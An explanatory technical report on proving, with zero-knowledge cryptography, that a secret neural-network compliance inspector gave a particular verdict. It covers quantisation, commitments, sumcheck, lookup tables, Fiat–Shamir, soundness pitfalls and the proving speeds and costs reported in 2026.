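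Another option is to use a second model J as judge and require that f(x) = 1 implies J(x) = 1. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) allows for something like this, noting that a formal specification can include neural networks that learn the meaning of concepts that are hard to define by hand. Everything in the formula is then computable, but a proof would show only that the inspector agrees with J, which may itself be wrong about the rules. The two models may well make the same mistakes if they learned from similar data. If J is public, the companies can also study its weights and look for records that J clears. The formula requires the inspector to clear those records too, so hiding the inspector's weights would achieve little. If J is secret, somebody has to vouch for it.

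The third substitute is to rewrite the rules as code. This has worked well in aviation. Cordeiro and colleagues describe ACAS Xu, a neural network that advises an aircraft on how to avoid another one, based on five measurements such as distance and speed. The engineers wrote nine requirements for it. One is that the network must never output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) explains that such controllers are easier to specify because sensor readings, unlike pixels, have a well-defined physical meaning.

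Some rules for companies resemble this. "Report any training run above an agreed size within 14 days" requires comparing two numbers with two limits. If companies entered the size and the dates in a form, a few lines of code could judge compliance without a neural network. If the facts appear only in work logs, something has to extract them, most likely another network, and V then depends on that network. Rules that contain words like "reasonable" or "material" are even harder to state precisely, because the drafters chose those words to leave room for judgement.

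AI might at least make the coding easier. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes that neural networks should write formally verified code instead of being deployed themselves. He reports success rates of 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. But verification only shows that code meets a formal specification, so a person would still have to decide whether that specification matches the rule.

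### Can anyone write a specification worth proving?

Researchers have had a similar argument about AI safety in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees, which a verifier derives from a formal safety specification and a model of the world. One example of a specification is that a system never takes an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. The paper concedes that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to formalise in general, but cites theoretical proposals for doing so and definitions of harm for particular contexts.

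Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is extremely sceptical that formal verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his main objection, that any proof will concern a simplified representation of the world, not the world itself. For example, the guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered the design of its onboard software, and nobody had proved that it would land. The reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, that a formal model at least makes them explicit, and that a guarantee can limit the probability of failure without ruling failure out. This doesn't settle how to write the specification, and a commenter on the reply asked how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology.

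The inspector is an easier case than most in this debate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes claims about a system's outputs from claims about outcomes in the world, and only the latter need a model of the world. Clauses A to E concern which verdict follows from which record, so Dickson's objection doesn't directly apply to them. It does apply to whether the record matches what the company did, which none of the seven clauses covers. Clause G is hard to state precisely, much as "harm" is.

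Recent surveys of the field are cautious but don't dismiss formal methods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) stated that current methods could not give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists verifying that a system meets its specification as a separate research area from building the system to meet it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that even if people can formally define only some aspects of a system, such as access controls and limits on leaking data, those aspects are worth securing. By that reasoning, the companies should not wait for a definition of "violation" before asking for proofs of the other clauses.

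Two theoretical papers might seem to rule out even this, though the first probably matters little for the inspector. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no finite verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every policy-compliant case of arbitrarily high complexity. The inspector's records cannot be arbitrarily complex. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 512-token record holds about one kilobyte of information. The result also assumes that the policy has been written down formally, and nobody has done that for clause G. The second paper, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), presents an impossibility theorem about gatekeeping AI agents.

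## How is a neural network's output proved without showing its weights?

Suppose the operator tells a company that the inspector's verdict on its record is "none", and attaches a proof that the weights committed to in April produce this verdict. To make the proof, the operator translates the network into equations between integers, commits to the secret numbers in them, and answers random challenges to show that the equations hold. The steps below mostly follow *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system that lets a developer prove how well a committed language model does on texts that an auditor chooses after the commitment.

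### From real numbers to integers

Proof systems of this kind calculate in a finite field, which consists of the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Addition and multiplication work as usual, except that results wrap around at p. If p is 101, for example, 60 + 50 = 9.

Neural networks usually run on floating-point numbers, which have a sign, a fixed number of digits and an exponent. Proving a floating-point calculation takes extra equations at every operation to handle the exponents and the rounding. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) estimated that proving a language model's matrix products in floating point would take over 1,200 times as long as proving them with integers. The estimate is rough because the paper measured only eight columns of each matrix in floating point and scaled up. This slowdown explains why most zkML deployments avoid floating point, as *Crypto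 x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes.

The operator therefore quantises the network. It multiplies each weight and each activation (a number that one layer passes to the next) by a fixed scale and rounds the result to an integer. With a scale of 10, 0.7 becomes 7, and −0.3 becomes −3, which is 98 modulo 101. The operator has to choose the scales before it sees the record, because scales that depend on the input make the proof require much more computation.

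Multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scales. The product 0.7 × 0.5 becomes 7 × 5 = 35, which stands for 0.35 at a scale of 100. To get back to a scale of 10, the operator must divide by 10 and drop the remainder, but a finite field has no such operation. Instead, the operator supplies the quotient 3 and the remainder 5, and the equations require that 35 = 3 × 10 + 5 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 9. Without the second condition, the operator could supply any quotient, because some remainder would always satisfy the first condition modulo 101. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "checks" for such conditions, which rule out wrong values without computing anything.

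The network is now a list of sums, products and checks. Some systems put all of them into one large set of equations, while others work layer by layer. Peng and colleagues think the second approach often suits neural networks better, as they already consist of layers.

### Committing to the weights

A single small layer is enough to show how the rest works. Its weights are the matrix

W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]

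and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The operator publishes one commitment for each row:

C₁ = 1·g₁ + 2·g₂ + ρ₁·h
C₂ = 3·g₁ + 4·g₂ + ρ₂·h

Here g₁, g₂ and h are public elements of a mathematical group, chosen so that nobody knows how they relate, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are random numbers that the operator keeps secret. Quantised weights take few different values, so without ρ₁ a company that suspected a particular row could compute its commitment and see whether it matched. With ρ₁, every value of C₁ is equally likely whatever the row contains, so no amount of computing power can recover the weights from it. The binding property is weaker, because an operator that worked out how g₁, g₂ and h relate could open C₁ to different weights. This requires solving the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible in groups of the size used in practice.

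Commitments of this type can also be added together. Anyone can compute 7·C₁ + 10·C₂, which is a commitment to 7·(1, 2) + 10·(3, 4) = (37, 54). A company can therefore compute a commitment to this combined row without learning its entries, 37 and 54.

### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

The layer receives x = (5, 6), and the operator claims that the output is y = (17, 39). This is correct, since 1·5 + 2·6 = 17 and 3·5 + 4·6 = 39. Instead of recomputing each entry, a checker can pick a random pair r, here (7, 10), and compare two numbers:

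r·y = 7·17 + 10·39 = 509 = 4 (mod 101)
(rᵀW)·x = 37·5 + 54·6 = 509 = 4 (mod 101)

If the operator had claimed (17, 40), the first number would have been 519, which is 14 modulo 101, and the two would not have matched. This false output passes only if the second random number is 0, which has a probability of 1/101, and any other false output has the same chance of passing. Liang and colleagues use a field with about 2²⁵⁵ elements, which makes the chance negligible.

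The checker has to choose r after the operator claims an output. An operator that knew r = (7, 10) beforehand could claim (27, 32), which also gives 4.

For a single vector, this check saves no work, because computing rᵀW takes as many multiplications as computing Wx. But a record of 512 tokens has 512 vectors that go through the same matrix. If the matrix has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, recomputing all the outputs takes about two billion multiplications, while the random check takes about six million. The companies don't know W, so they can't compute rᵀW themselves, and the operator also has to prove that (rᵀW)·x equals 4.

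### The sumcheck protocol

The sumcheck protocol proves a claim about a long sum while the verifier does very little of the addition. In general form, the claim is

Σ g(b₁, …, bₙ) = c

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ ways of setting b₁, …, bₙ to 0 or 1, and g is a polynomial of degree at most μ in each variable. The protocol starts with c₀ = c and has n rounds. Round k goes as follows:

1. The operator sends a polynomial in one variable, gₖ(X) = Σ g(v₁, …, vₖ₋₁, X, bₖ₊₁, …, bₙ), where the sum runs over the variables that are still open.
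2. The company checks that gₖ(0) + gₖ(1) = cₖ₋₁.
3. The company picks a random vₖ, and the new claim is that the remaining sum equals cₖ = gₖ(vₖ).

Each round replaces one variable with a random number, which halves the number of terms. After n rounds, the only claim left is that g equals cₙ at the single point (v₁, …, vₙ).

The sum 37·5 + 54·6 has two terms, so it needs one round. The operator uses a polynomial whose value is the first term at X = 0 and the second at X = 1:

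g(X) = (37 + 17X)(5 + X) = 84 + 21X + 17X² (mod 101)

The company checks that g(0) + g(1) = 84 + 21 = 105, which is 4 modulo 101, as claimed. It then picks a random number, say 3, and gets g(3) = 98. It knows the input, so it can work out for itself that the second factor is 5 + 3 = 8. The first factor must then be 88, since 88·8 = 704, which is 98 modulo 101. All that remains is to prove that 37 + 17·3 = 88, or equivalently that −2·37 + 3·54 = 88.

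The company already has a commitment to (37, 54), which it computed from C₁ and C₂. The operator gives a short proof that the two committed numbers, multiplied by −2 and 3 respectively and then added, give 88. This step is called opening the commitment, although it doesn't reveal the row. In a real system, the operator treats each matrix as a list of a polynomial's values at points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. The polynomial's value at any other point is a weighted sum of the matrix entries. The opening proves the value at one random point, so cryptographers call the scheme a polynomial commitment.

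If the operator had claimed (17, 40), it would have to prove a sum of 14, so it would need to send a different polynomial, such as 89 + 21X + 17X². At 3 this polynomial equals 2, so the committed weights would have to produce 76, but they produce 88. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so the operator avoids such a mismatch for at most 2 of the 101 numbers the company might pick. In general, a false claim passes all n rounds with a probability of at most μn/p. The longest sumcheck in the system of Liang and colleagues covers about eight million numbers in 23 rounds with degree 4, which limits this probability to 92 in 2²⁵⁵.

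As described so far, the protocol leaks information about the weights. The company sees that g(0) = 84 and knows that the input was 5, so it can divide to get 37, which is 7 times one secret weight plus 10 times another. After enough records, it could solve for the whole matrix. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) identifies two sources of such leaks: the polynomials the operator sends in each round and the values it reveals at the end. The operator masks both with random polynomials. The mask on the layer's values is zero wherever the variables are all 0 or 1, so it doesn't change the numbers in the network.

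### Softmax and other non-linear steps

Between the matrix products, a network applies functions that cannot be written as a few sums and products. One of the simplest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Language models use it to compute attention weights, which set how much each token influences the processing of the others.

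The usual solution is a public table that lists every allowed input with its output. To prove that ReLU turned −3 into 0, the operator shows that the pair (98, 0) is in the ReLU table, without revealing which pair it looked up. It can do this for millions of pairs at once. It first uses a random multiplier to combine each pair into a single number. Let sᵢ be the numbers from the network, tⱼ those from the table, and mⱼ the number of times the network uses entry j. Then, for a random number β,

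Σ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)

If the network used a pair that is not in the table, the left side would have a term that no term on the right could match, so the two sides would differ for almost every β. Each side is a sum, so sumcheck can verify it. The companies compute the table themselves because letting the operator choose it would also let the operator choose the function.

Softmax requires exponentials of numbers from a wide range. A single lookup table for 24-bit numbers, for example, would need 16.8 million entries. Liang and colleagues split each number into digits and give each digit its own table, which works because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. Splitting a 24-bit number into two 12-bit digits requires only two tables of 4,096 entries each.

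### From the verdict back to the record

The companies start from the verdict and work backwards through the network. Its last step compares the scores for "violation" and "none", and a range check shows that the winning score is not the smaller one. Sumcheck then reduces a claim about the last layer's output to two claims, one about that layer's weights and one about its input. The operator proves the claim about the weights by opening a commitment. The layer's input is the previous layer's output, so the companies repeat the procedure for the previous layer.

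At each step, the companies check that the claim left over from one layer is the same claim the next proof addresses. Without this check, the proofs could all be valid but concern unrelated layers. At the first layer, the remaining claim is about the record, which the companies can evaluate themselves. If the verdict were false, the claim at every layer would also be false, unless a random number happened to hide the error, and the operator would eventually have to open a commitment to a value that doesn't match the weights.

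Liang and colleagues add up the chances of error for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The total is about 1 in 2¹²⁷ if the discrete logarithm problem and the proofs used to open commitments are as hard to break as the paper assumes.

Sanjaya and colleagues split the proof by cutting a network into sections and proving each one separately, so that many processors can work at the same time. The operator commits once to the activations at each cut, and the proofs on both sides refer to that commitment. Because the commitment is binding, the output of one section has to be the input of the next. The masks need care because the operator opens the same commitment at least twice.

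### Replacing the companies' random choices with a hash

In the procedure so far, a company has to be online and pick random numbers while the operator answers. This would be inconvenient with twelve companies and thousands of verdicts. A company also couldn't convince anyone else of the result, because outsiders couldn't tell whether it had picked its numbers at random or arranged them with the operator.

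The Fiat–Shamir method removes this exchange. Whenever the protocol needs a random number, the operator hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result. In the small example, r would be a hash of the commitments and the claimed output, so an operator that changed (17, 39) to (27, 32) would get a different r. The companies recompute the hashes when they check the proof. With no exchange needed, the proof is a file that anyone can check at any time. If the record is confidential, the operator can replace it with a commitment so that the other eleven companies can check the proof without reading the record.

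Fiat–Shamir lets a dishonest operator privately try false outputs until a hash value allows one to pass. This would take about a hundred attempts modulo 101, but too many attempts to complete in a field with 2²⁵⁵ elements.

### The quantised model and the original

A company that accepts the proof knows that a public series of integer operations, applied to this record using weights that match April's commitment, produces "none". It doesn't learn whether "none" is the right verdict, or anything about the floating-point model that the operator converted to integers. The two versions can differ considerably.

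Yoon and colleagues measured the difference on nine language models using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Storing the weights in 8 bits raised perplexity by no more than about 20%. Storing the activations in 8 bits raised it more than tenfold for most models, which needed at least 12 or 14 bits to stay close to their original perplexity.

Tables caused worse failures. With 65,536 entries per table, small models such as GPT-2 were almost unaffected, but the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion parameters, rose roughly 1,500-fold. The cause was a normalisation step that needs the inverse square root of numbers between 0 and about 65,461. The table's entries were about 1 apart across this range, so in one such step 66% of the inputs were mapped to the entry for zero. Giving this one function a table with 256 times as many entries brought perplexity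 back to within 1% of the level without tables. Yoon and colleagues simulated the quantised models and left some operations, such as the attention scores, in floating point, so a complete integer version might do somewhat worse.

*ZKTorch* (2025) reports a better result, with quantised models about as accurate as the standard baselines of MLPerf, a widely used set of machine-learning benchmarks. The two findings are compatible, because Yoon and colleagues could also repair the damage once they found it. But an operator that chooses a precision because it worked on a small model may get a very poor inspector.

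The simplest remedy is to use the quantised model as the inspector, so that the proofs and the specification both concern the program that judges the records. If quantisation makes the inspector falsely accuse more often, it will fail clause B. Integer sums also come out the same on every machine, whereas floating-point addition can give different results depending on the order of the additions, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains.

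Some researchers have tried to prove the floating-point computation instead. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the operator compute each non-linear function in full 64-bit precision and use the exact result in the next layer. The operator then proves that a simple polynomial from a public table gives nearly the same value. For GeLU, a smoother relative of ReLU, the table has only 70 entries, and one evaluation takes about 5,800 equations, compared with 6.8 million when the function is written out directly in floating point.

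They tested a small language model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It was right 85.65% of the time in floating point and 77.14% in their fixed-point version. That much lost accuracy would be disastrous for an inspector that may falsely accuse on only 0.1% of lawful records. However, Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that better-chosen precision could avoid much of the loss. The floating-point proof for this 11-million-parameter model took about 37 hours.

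The method of Riasi and colleagues proves only that each non-linear result is within a certain tolerance of the correct value. An operator could in principle push thousands of activations slightly in the same direction and perhaps change a close verdict. Integer proofs don't allow this, since each table entry gives exactly one output.

A compromise is to quantise only the matrix products. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company Attestable says it does this and proves all non-linear operations in floating point. But noze points out that the company's technical post describes the limitation in two different ways.

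### Does the architecture have to be public?

Both Liang and colleagues and Sanjaya and colleagues assume that everyone knows the model's architecture, meaning the number, size and type of its layers. The companies need the architecture to know which equations to check. They also see the tables and the quantisation scales, which can reveal a little about the weights. In a common method, the scale is the largest absolute value in a matrix divided by the largest integer available, so anyone who knows the scale can work out the size of the largest weight.

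*Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that hides the network's architecture as well as its weights. It represents the network as a graph of matrix operations and proves one by one that they were done correctly. The operator then publishes only a second proof, which shows that it holds valid proofs for the whole graph. The size of this second proof and the time to check it grow only logarithmically with the size of the computation.

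Hiding the inspector's architecture probably does more harm than good. The easiest ways to meet clauses A and D rely on a public last step and a public first step, and if the architecture were secret, the operator would have to prove separately that these steps exist. The white-box attacks that justify secrecy depend on the weights, which the operator can retrain every month without changing the architecture.

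### When an equation is missing

The probability of 1 in 2¹²⁷ assumes that the protocol is implemented correctly. A programmer who turns a network into equations might leave one out, and the system would then accept values that no correct computation produces. Xue and colleagues note that missing constraints in deployed zero-knowledge systems have let attackers forge transactions and bypass verification entirely. Such an error is hard for the companies to notice because they see only the proof, which the checking program accepts.

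The Fiat–Shamir method has also failed in practice. Sanjaya and colleagues stress that it is secure only if each hash covers every earlier message. Developers of several proof systems have had to correct code that left something out of the hash. Sanjaya and colleagues also cite recent work which found that the method is secure only if the computation being proved has fewer successive steps than it takes to compute the hash function and the commitment. If a network has too many steps, splitting it into sections with separate proofs can keep each section below the limit.

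Software can find some of the missing constraints. Xue and colleagues mention an analyser for one widely used proof system that flags values the prover fills in but no equation restricts. Proving takes less time with fewer equations, so developers have a reason to delete checks that look superfluous. Many are, but deleting a necessary one would leave a constraint missing. Xue and colleagues' own tool deletes a check only if it can show that the remaining equations still imply it. The smaller system therefore accepts nothing that the original would have rejected, but it will still lack any equation that was missing from the original. In tests on circuits (the sets of equations) from two zkML frameworks, the tool removed 25.5% of the equations on average and up to 48.7%.

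Some fixes change the proof system itself. Riasi and colleagues found that ordinary lookup proofs were not strict enough for their tables, because such proofs show that several numbers are in a table but not that the numbers belong together. They added equations that require the numbers to belong together.

The companies could also hire someone to review the equations by hand. A reviewer is much easier to find than an auditor to inspect the model, because the reviewer never needs to see the weights. If the architecture is public, each company can appoint its own reviewer. Reviewers need to repeat the work only when the operator changes the architecture, the quantisation or the proof software.

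## What does a proof of inference cost in 2026?

Proving a verdict takes far more computation than producing it. Sanjaya and colleagues measured both for GPT-2, a language model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. On a machine with 192 processor cores, the model processed 64 tokens in 94.55 milliseconds. Proving the result with zkGPT, a proof system from 2025, took 147.7 seconds on the same machine, about 1,560 times as long.

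By November 2026 the gap had narrowed considerably. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves about 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta. The system runs on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), and uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development, which is close to the inspector's job.

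Earlier systems were much slower or handled only simpler networks. zkCNN proved the outputs of image classifiers. In the informal survey *Verifiable AI Inference*, dcolley (2026) gives a time of about 15 minutes for zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a 13-billion-parameter language model. *ZKTorch* estimates that general-purpose proof systems, which turn a whole network into one set of equations, could take hundreds of hours for a single run of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. ZKTorch instead builds 61 common types of layer from basic operations that each have their own proof method. This makes it up to six times as fast as an earlier general-purpose framework, and its proofs are at most a third the size of those from some specialised systems. In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) also give each operation a reusable proof method, so an operator that changed the inspector's architecture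 wouldn't need a new proof system.

### Speeds reported in 2026

Three more systems from 2026 prove inference for modest-sized language models. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves every token that a model writes in response to a prompt, and can spread the work over several machines. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves a whole conversation between a model and its software tools. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs with commitments. The table compares them with zkGPT, zkComposer (Sanjaya and colleagues' system, which splits a proof into sections) and FlashProve. Dashes mark missing figures.

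| System and source | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving | Checking | Proof size | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT, measured by Sanjaya and colleagues | GPT-2 | 64 | 192 cores, 755 GB of memory | 147.7 s | – | – | main layers |
| zkComposer, Sanjaya and colleagues | GPT-2 | – | same machine | up to 6.84 times faster than zkGPT | – | – | main layers |
| zkAgent, Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 | 512 | – | 0.40 s per token | 0.42 s | – | all steps from input tokens to output |
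| DeepProve, Gailly and colleagues | GPT-2 | – | – | 174 tokens per minute | 1 to 3.7 s | – | full model |
| DeepProve, Gailly and colleagues | Gemma 3 | – | – | 86 tokens per minute | 1 to 3.7 s | – | full model |
| NanoZK, Wang | one transformer block, 128 numbers per token | – | one CPU, 64 GB of memory | 94.2 s | 1.7 s for the attention part | 5.7 KB | one block |
| FlashProve, Help Net Security | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 1,024 | one H100, 24 CPU cores, 290 GB of memory | 110 tokens per second | 17 to 21 s | 18.78 MB | full model |

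It is hard to tell from these figures how long a proof about the inspector would take, partly because "per token" can mean different things. A chatbot may write hundreds of tokens, and each requires another run of the network. Older systems produced a separate proof for each run. Wang and colleagues instead use a single proof that covers one pass over the finished text. That pass repeats every step the model took while writing, because a language model's calculation for a token depends only on the tokens before it. They report a 767-fold speedup over zkGPT.

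The inspector would gain much less from this method because it reads 512 tokens and writes one verdict, which takes only one pass anyway. zkAgent takes 0.40 seconds per token read, about a sixth of the 2.3 seconds that Sanjaya and colleagues measured for zkGPT, though the comparison is rough because the texts had different lengths. At zkAgent's rate, proving a verdict from an inspector the size of GPT-2 would take nearly three and a half minutes.

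DeepProve would need about three minutes per record for GPT-2 and six for Gemma 3, if its rates apply to tokens that the model reads as well as to those it writes. Google's Gemma 3 models vary widely in size, and the test probably used one of the smallest, since the rate was half that of GPT-2. With the work spread over several machines, DeepProve reached 1,855 tokens per minute. At that rate, a record would take about 17 seconds.

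Overhead ratios are also hard to compare. A 2026 paper that noze looked at put the overhead of proving a small network at around 1,000 times, but the paper's timings, 0.6 seconds for the proof and 0.008 seconds for the network, give a ratio of 75. The ratio also depends on how well the developers tuned the ordinary run. FlashProve's ratio of 72 is relative to vLLM, widely used software for running language models efficiently, on eight H100s, and would have been lower relative to slower software.

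### Incomplete proofs

Some systems prove only part of the computation. Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token. Wang and colleagues say that earlier proofs left out the first step, which looks up a list of numbers for each token, and the last, which chooses the output. The first step matters for the inspector because the lookup table is part of the secret weights, so the companies cannot do the lookup themselves. An operator that didn't have to prove the lookup could feed the network the numbers for a different record.

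NanoZK lets an auditor with little time check only the layers that affect the output most. Wang says full soundness still requires checking every layer, because an operator that knew which layers the auditor would skip could cheat in those layers.

A fast proof may also fail to hide the weights. DeepProve is meant for users who don't trust a cloud provider to run the right model, and those users may need correctness but not secrecy. Its developer, Lagrange Labs, says the proofs expose neither weights nor inputs, but the inspector's operator should still confirm this for the version it runs. The masks that keep sumcheck from leaking the weights add work, so a speed measured without them would be too high.

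### A month of verdicts on one graphics card

FlashProve comes closest to the inspector's task. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that FlashProve's main benchmark checks one output token per request within a 1,024-token window. The inspector's verdict is also a single token, and its records are 512 tokens long.

At 110 tokens per second, a full request takes about 9.3 seconds to prove. One card running all month could prove about 280,000 requests, or about 23,000 for each of the twelve companies. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, each proof costs less than a cent and the whole month costs about $2,200. Shorter records would presumably cost less.

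The operator also has to commit to the weights of each new version of the model. This takes about 39 minutes, and the commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests. That time is negligible for a monthly update, since one card would take almost five years to prove that many requests.

Checking a proof takes longer than producing it, although it doesn't need a GPU. A check takes 21 seconds on one processor thread and 17 seconds on 24, so a company with many proofs would finish sooner by checking a different one on each thread. Its 23,000 proofs would then take under six hours on 24 threads, provided the checks don't slow one another down. The proofs would fill more than 400 gigabytes, which is tolerable for a company but much more than the records themselves.

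The model must be a mixture of experts, meaning it contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. Llama 4 Maverick uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token. A dense inspector, which uses all its parameters for every token, would need another proof system. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, and that it proves an integer version of the model without random sampling of the output.

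The restriction to integer arithmetic means that a chatbot company already serving a floating-point model cannot simply add proofs to its replies. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's preferred token at every position. This mismatch doesn't matter if the inspector is itself the integer model, and its verdict needs no random sampling.

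The software is less mature than its reported speeds suggest. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. But Help Net Security reports that the paper, the Lean version and the running code may not match exactly. The faster of the two checking programs has no formal guarantee, though it agreed with the Lean one on every test proof. Ticong reports that FlashProve's repository describes it as an unmaintained research artifact. Anthropic measured the speeds itself, but its code is public, so anyone with suitable hardware can download Meta's weights and repeat the tests.

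### Attestable's claim

Attestable's system, which quantises only the matrix products, would be useful for longer records if it works as claimed. In August 2026, CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* reported the start-up's announcement of a mathematical breakthrough that makes zero-knowledge proofs practical for AI systems. The company's technical post, as noze quotes it, gives a speed of 53 tokens per second on one H100 for a single text of 16,000 tokens, using Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters. The proofs take up 4.35 to 7.92 mebibytes (a mebibyte is slightly more than a megabyte), and checking one takes 157 to 648 milliseconds.

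Attestable calls these "alpha results" and expects to improve them. But noze found on 12 August that the post didn't name the proof system, analyse its soundness, or say how much memory the prover needs. It also found nothing that an outsider could run. Infobae's account of Anthropic's technical report, from November, says that Attestable had still not published its code. Outsiders therefore could not review the company's software or use it to reproduce the benchmarks.

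The claimed speed is plausible, since FlashProve reached a similar speed on the same type of GPU. Soundness is harder to accept without review, because a missing equation would undermine it while making the benchmark figures look better. Even if every number in the post were accurate, the twelve companies would have good reason to reject proofs from Attestable's system until outside cryptographers had examined it.

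### Where the extra work comes from

Moving numbers in and out of memory takes much of the time. Sanjaya and colleagues found that zkGPT stopped getting faster beyond 16 threads because the extra threads mostly waited for data. Its peak memory use rose from 240.5 to 532.4 gigabytes when the text grew from 64 to 256 tokens.

Memory use is high partly because the numbers are large. In a field with about 2²⁵⁵ elements, each number takes 32 bytes, whereas a quantised weight needs one byte or less. *ZKTorch* notes that some proof systems use 32-bit or 64-bit fields instead, but the random challenges still have to come from a much larger set. With only 2³² possible challenges, the longest sumcheck of Liang and colleagues would accept a false claim with probability up to 92 in 2³², or about 1 in 47 million. A dishonest operator using Fiat–Shamir could make that many attempts.

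Splitting the proof into sections can save either time or memory. Sanjaya and colleagues made zkGPT up to 6.84 times faster by proving the sections in parallel, and reduced its peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1 by proving them one after another. FlashProve uses a similar idea to handle a 400-billion-parameter model on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. At four bits per weight, the weights alone take up 200 gigabytes, so FlashProve keeps them in the computer's main memory and sends them to the GPU in segments about the size of a layer.

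Longer texts also take more work per token, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Attestable's speed fell from 77 tokens per second for four texts of 4,000 tokens each to 53 for one text of 16,000. Attention was the bottleneck in NanoZK too. When Wang increased how many numbers represent each token from 16 to 256, the time to prove attention rose from 0.9 to 184 seconds. The time for the other main part of each block stayed at about 6.3 seconds because its set of equations had a fixed size.

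Yang and colleagues also blame the large number of non-linear operations, such as softmax, and the need to imitate real numbers in a finite field. Better lookup methods have reduced this overhead. NanoZK uses tables with 65,536 entries and needs one equation per lookup. Once the table is ready, the proving time of ZKTorch's lookup method doesn't depend on the table's size. This could be valuable for the inspector, since Yoon and colleagues found that too coarse a table could ruin a model's accuracy.

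Commitments add computing time. The operator commits to the weights once per update, but in many systems it also commits to intermediate values for every record. Some systems also need preparation for each network shape. In NanoZK this took almost nine minutes for an attention layer with 128 numbers per token, but the operator can reuse the result for every record and for later updates that keep the same shape.

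Better hardware reduces proving time, though adding processors doesn't always help much. Wang found that proving layers in parallel on one CPU was only 2.66 times as fast, because the cores competed for the same cache. He projects that NanoZK would prove all of GPT-2 in about 14 minutes one layer at a time, or about two minutes on twelve GPUs. Both figures are extrapolations, since he measured complete blocks only up to 128 numbers per token, while GPT-2 uses 768, and assumed that a GPU would do the slowest operation 15 to 30 times as fast as a CPU.

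Spreading a proof over more machines finishes it sooner but doesn't reduce the total work, so it does little to lower the cost of each verdict. Better protocols reduce the work itself. According to Anthropic's report, as Infobae describes it, an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model. At FlashProve's rate, the same proof would take about nine seconds, which is more than 5,000 times faster, although some of the improvement may come from hardware.

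### How large an inspector can the operator prove now?

Two assessments from earlier in 2026 were much less optimistic. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) stated that zero-knowledge proofs remained infeasible for large models. In September, Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) placed zkML at frontier scale under "Requires R&D" in a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems in use. This category means that foundational research exists but key components are missing and roughly five to ten years away.

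In his ratings, Ansari takes the more conservative view where academic and vendor sources disagree. If the literature doesn't address cheating, he assumes that someone may try it. Under these rules, an unreviewed claim like Attestable's would not raise the rating. FlashProve, which appeared less than two months later, is stronger evidence because it has public code and a proof that its protocol is sound.

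FlashProve shows that model size alone no longer justifies the February assessment. Ansari's rating remains reasonable for a frontier chatbot, which handles long conversations, usually in floating point and with random sampling. Five to ten years now looks too long for an inspector that reads a page and answers with one word. The main thing missing is maintained software that outside experts have reviewed.

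Inference by an inspector the size of GPT-2 is clearly provable. According to the *DeepProve* repository, Lagrange's public code covers GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2 from the first step to the choice of the next token. An operator that wants a much more capable inspector could use a mixture of experts with up to 400 billion parameters, if it accepts a research prototype. Dense models with tens of billions of parameters are a more awkward choice, because FlashProve doesn't support them and the fast results for them come from Attestable.

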